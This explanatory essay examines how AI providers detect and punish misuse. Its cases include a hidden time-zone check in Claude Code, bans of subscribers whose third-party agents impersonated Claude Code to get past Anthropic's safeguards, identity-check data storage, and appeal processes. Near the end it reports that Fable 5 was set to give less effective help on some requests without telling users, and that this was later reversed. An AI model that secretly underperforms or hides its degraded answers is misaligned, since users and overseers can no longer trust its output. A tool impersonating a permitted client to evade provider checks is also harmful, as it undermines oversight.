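Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, so Anthropic can build checks into the program. Malwarebytes explains that one check tested whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi. If it was, the program marked the text it sent to Anthropic in a way that a reader would not notice.

A user called LegitMichel777 discovered the check and published the finding. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had disguised the code and left it out of the release notes. The user called the hidden reporting "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that a program with full access to a customer's files could do much worse. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that the check was an experiment, begun in March 2026, to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the team had since introduced stronger protections.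 Anthropic removed the check but had not published a detailed account of it by the time of Malwarebytes's article.

A laptop's time zone is a rough sign of its user's location, which is relevant because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It can be wrong, since somebody who has moved abroad may keep the old setting. It also doesn't distinguish people from software or honest customers from distillers. LegitMichel777 argued that skilled attackers could easily avoid the time zone check. If so, it would mainly have caught careless resellers and ordinary users.

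### Subscribers who ran other companies' agents

Some customers lost access because of how their use was priced rather than because it was harmful. In late 2025 and early 2026, many programmers connected their Claude subscriptions to third-party agent tools such as OpenCode and OpenClaw (earlier called Clawdbot). These tools can keep a model working for hours, so a heavy user could get far more usage from a flat monthly fee than the same money would buy through the API.

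On 9 January 2026 the tools stopped connecting (PiunikaWeb, 2026). According to VentureBeat, they had presented themselves to Anthropic as its own program, Claude Code, and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against this. Shihipar acknowledged that the change had also triggered abuse filters that automatically banned some users by mistake, and said that Anthropic was reversing those bans.

Anthropic had reasons apart from revenue for blocking the tools. Acidbath quotes Shihipar as saying that they "generate unusual traffic patterns without any of the usual telemetry", meaning the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. An abusive pool may also produce unusual traffic without this data, so allowing the tools would have made such a pool harder to find.

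Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms already prohibited automated access without an API key or explicit permission, but many subscribers seem to have thought that third-party tools were acceptable. According to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, the terms did not explicitly say until mid-February that a subscription login may be used only in Claude Code and Claude.ai. Anthropic had already tightened enforcement by then.

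In the same month, Google restricted subscribers who had used OpenClaw with its Gemini models. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one participant argued that the terms did not explicitly ban such tools. A notice in the discussion later announced an automated unban for all affected accounts. Participants admitted using the tools, so Google's detector may have worked correctly, and the dispute was over whether using them deserved a suspension.

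Anthropic later let subscribers use the tools again if they paid for that use separately, and gave those affected a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole*. Charging for the extra use removes most of the reason to ban anyone for it. This doesn't address the complaint by OpenClaw's creator, reported by TechDefused, that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own tool and then shut out the open-source one. Anthropic said engineering constraints made the limit necessary.

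### Who bears the cost

Small firms that use several keys and researchers who run repetitive tests risk being wrongly flagged because their work can look like distillation, as it did in Khilar's experiments. A large customer may have a contact at the provider who can correct the mistake, while a small one may have only an appeal form.

People who share an internet connection are harder to count. iGuides' *Жителей РФ массово блокируют в популярнейшей нейросети* mentions complaints from people who lost access after changing devices or working through a corporate virtual private network (VPN), which routes employees' traffic through the company's servers. Some were subscribers to company plans in the United States. A corporate VPN can make a hundred employees appear at one internet address, or one employee seem to move between countries. The complaints are users' own accounts, and nobody outside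 Anthropic can tell whether the VPN was the cause.

Some people can't pass an identity check because their government has cancelled their documents. DW reports that Russian authorities have cancelled the identity cards of some opposition activists abroad, typically citing a formal reason such as false information in the document. The lawyer Maxim Olenichev explains that a Russian without a valid card can't obtain a passport. Anthropic's identity check requires a physical government document, so an exile in this position could fail it without having done anything suspicious.

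A mistaken suspension does more harm when one account gives access to many services. In November 2026, Google suspended a developer's entire account, and he said he had lost access to it. Google admitted that its security system had produced a false positive and said his use of AI was unrelated, according to NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*. A Google account may hold years of email and photos, so a suspension can cut a customer off from much more than the service the provider wanted to protect.

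Governments can also shut out lawful customers. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that the interruption lasted 19 days and that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### What happens to the passport pictures

Customers who pass a check still give up some privacy. Persona, the company that checks documents for Anthropic, stores the images. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Persona's contract allows it to use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data, and to share it beyond the two companies only if the law requires it.

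These promises limit deliberate misuse but can't rule out a break-in. A company that verifies people for many clients is an attractive target because it holds so much passport and face data. A customer can replace a stolen API key within minutes, but replacing a passport takes much longer, and a face can't be replaced. The permission to use data to improve fraud prevention also means that a customer's data may be used for more than that customer's own check.

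Deleting the images soon after the check would reduce the damage from a theft. However, Anthropic views verification records when it reviews appeals, so early deletion could make mistakes harder to correct. As a compromise, a provider could keep the images only until the appeal deadline passes. Checking fewer people would also limit the damage. If a provider with 10 million users asks 1% of them for documents, a thief could steal at most 100,000 sets instead of 10 million. The burden then falls on people whose accounts look unusual, including those who travel often or use a VPN.

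### Limits, reasons and review

A provider can restrict a suspicious account before closing it. Suppose a distiller sends ten requests a minute and the provider takes three days to review the case. The distiller would collect 43,200 answers in that time without a limit, but only 300 with a limit of 100 requests a day. Under the same limit, a lawful start-up that runs 20,000 tests a night would lose three nights of work but keep its account and its data.

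Companies already have measures milder than a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and restrictions as well as termination. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn users and to limit or slow their access. Anthropic's ban figures don't show how often it tried a milder measure first. Google told customers in November 2026 that its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or its programming tool Antigravity was to warn the user and then disable only that service. In February, however, subscribers on its forum had complained of restrictions without any warning.

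A warning helps an honest customer more if it explains the problem. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" customers of its reasons. If Anthropic had told the user in Georgia which rule he was accused of breaking, he could have responded, perhaps with proof of where he lived. A company accused of running an account pool could send invoices showing that it owns all the keys.

Banned customers also need a way to appeal. Anthropic lets them log in to fill out an appeal form, and those on individual plans can still export their data. Google is expanding recovery by text message, which suits an owner whose account looks hijacked but doesn't show whether the owner has misused it. Providers could also look for mistakes among people who never appeal by re-examining a random sample of bans. If 30 out of 1,000 sampled bans were wrong, the true share would probably be between 2% and 4%, or roughly 230,000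 to 460,000 of 11.4 million bans.

Teams that test models could register their work in advance, naming the benchmark, the keys and the dates. A distiller could register too, so the provider would have to compare the requests with the registration. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so a team that sent thousands of others would stand out. Identity checks after a warning sign are another safeguard, but only if passing them helps the customer. The subscriber in New Zealand says he supplied his passport and lost his account anyway.

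### Should the signals stay secret?

Providers have good reason to hide their detection signals, because abusers who know a signal can try to avoid it, and some of Khilar's simulated campaigns succeeded. The time-zone check would have lost much of its value if Anthropic had described it in the release notes. But customers can't correct a misleading signal they don't know about, and outsiders can't judge whether a hidden signal is fair.

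The case for secrecy is weaker when a provider also hides the penalty. The programmer Willison (2026) reported on his blog that in June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing leading language models, without telling the user. Anthropic argued that this would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. An honest researcher among them might mistake the weaker answers for the model's real ability.

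After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

A provider can tell a customer what the penalty is and which rule it believes the customer broke, without revealing the signal that led to the flag. A notice such as "We believe you are reselling access" gives an honest company something to answer and reveals little about how the provider reached that view. A real reseller would learn that the provider has noticed, but it would learn that from a ban too. A provider could also let an independent auditor examine the signals in confidence and publish how often they flag honest customers.
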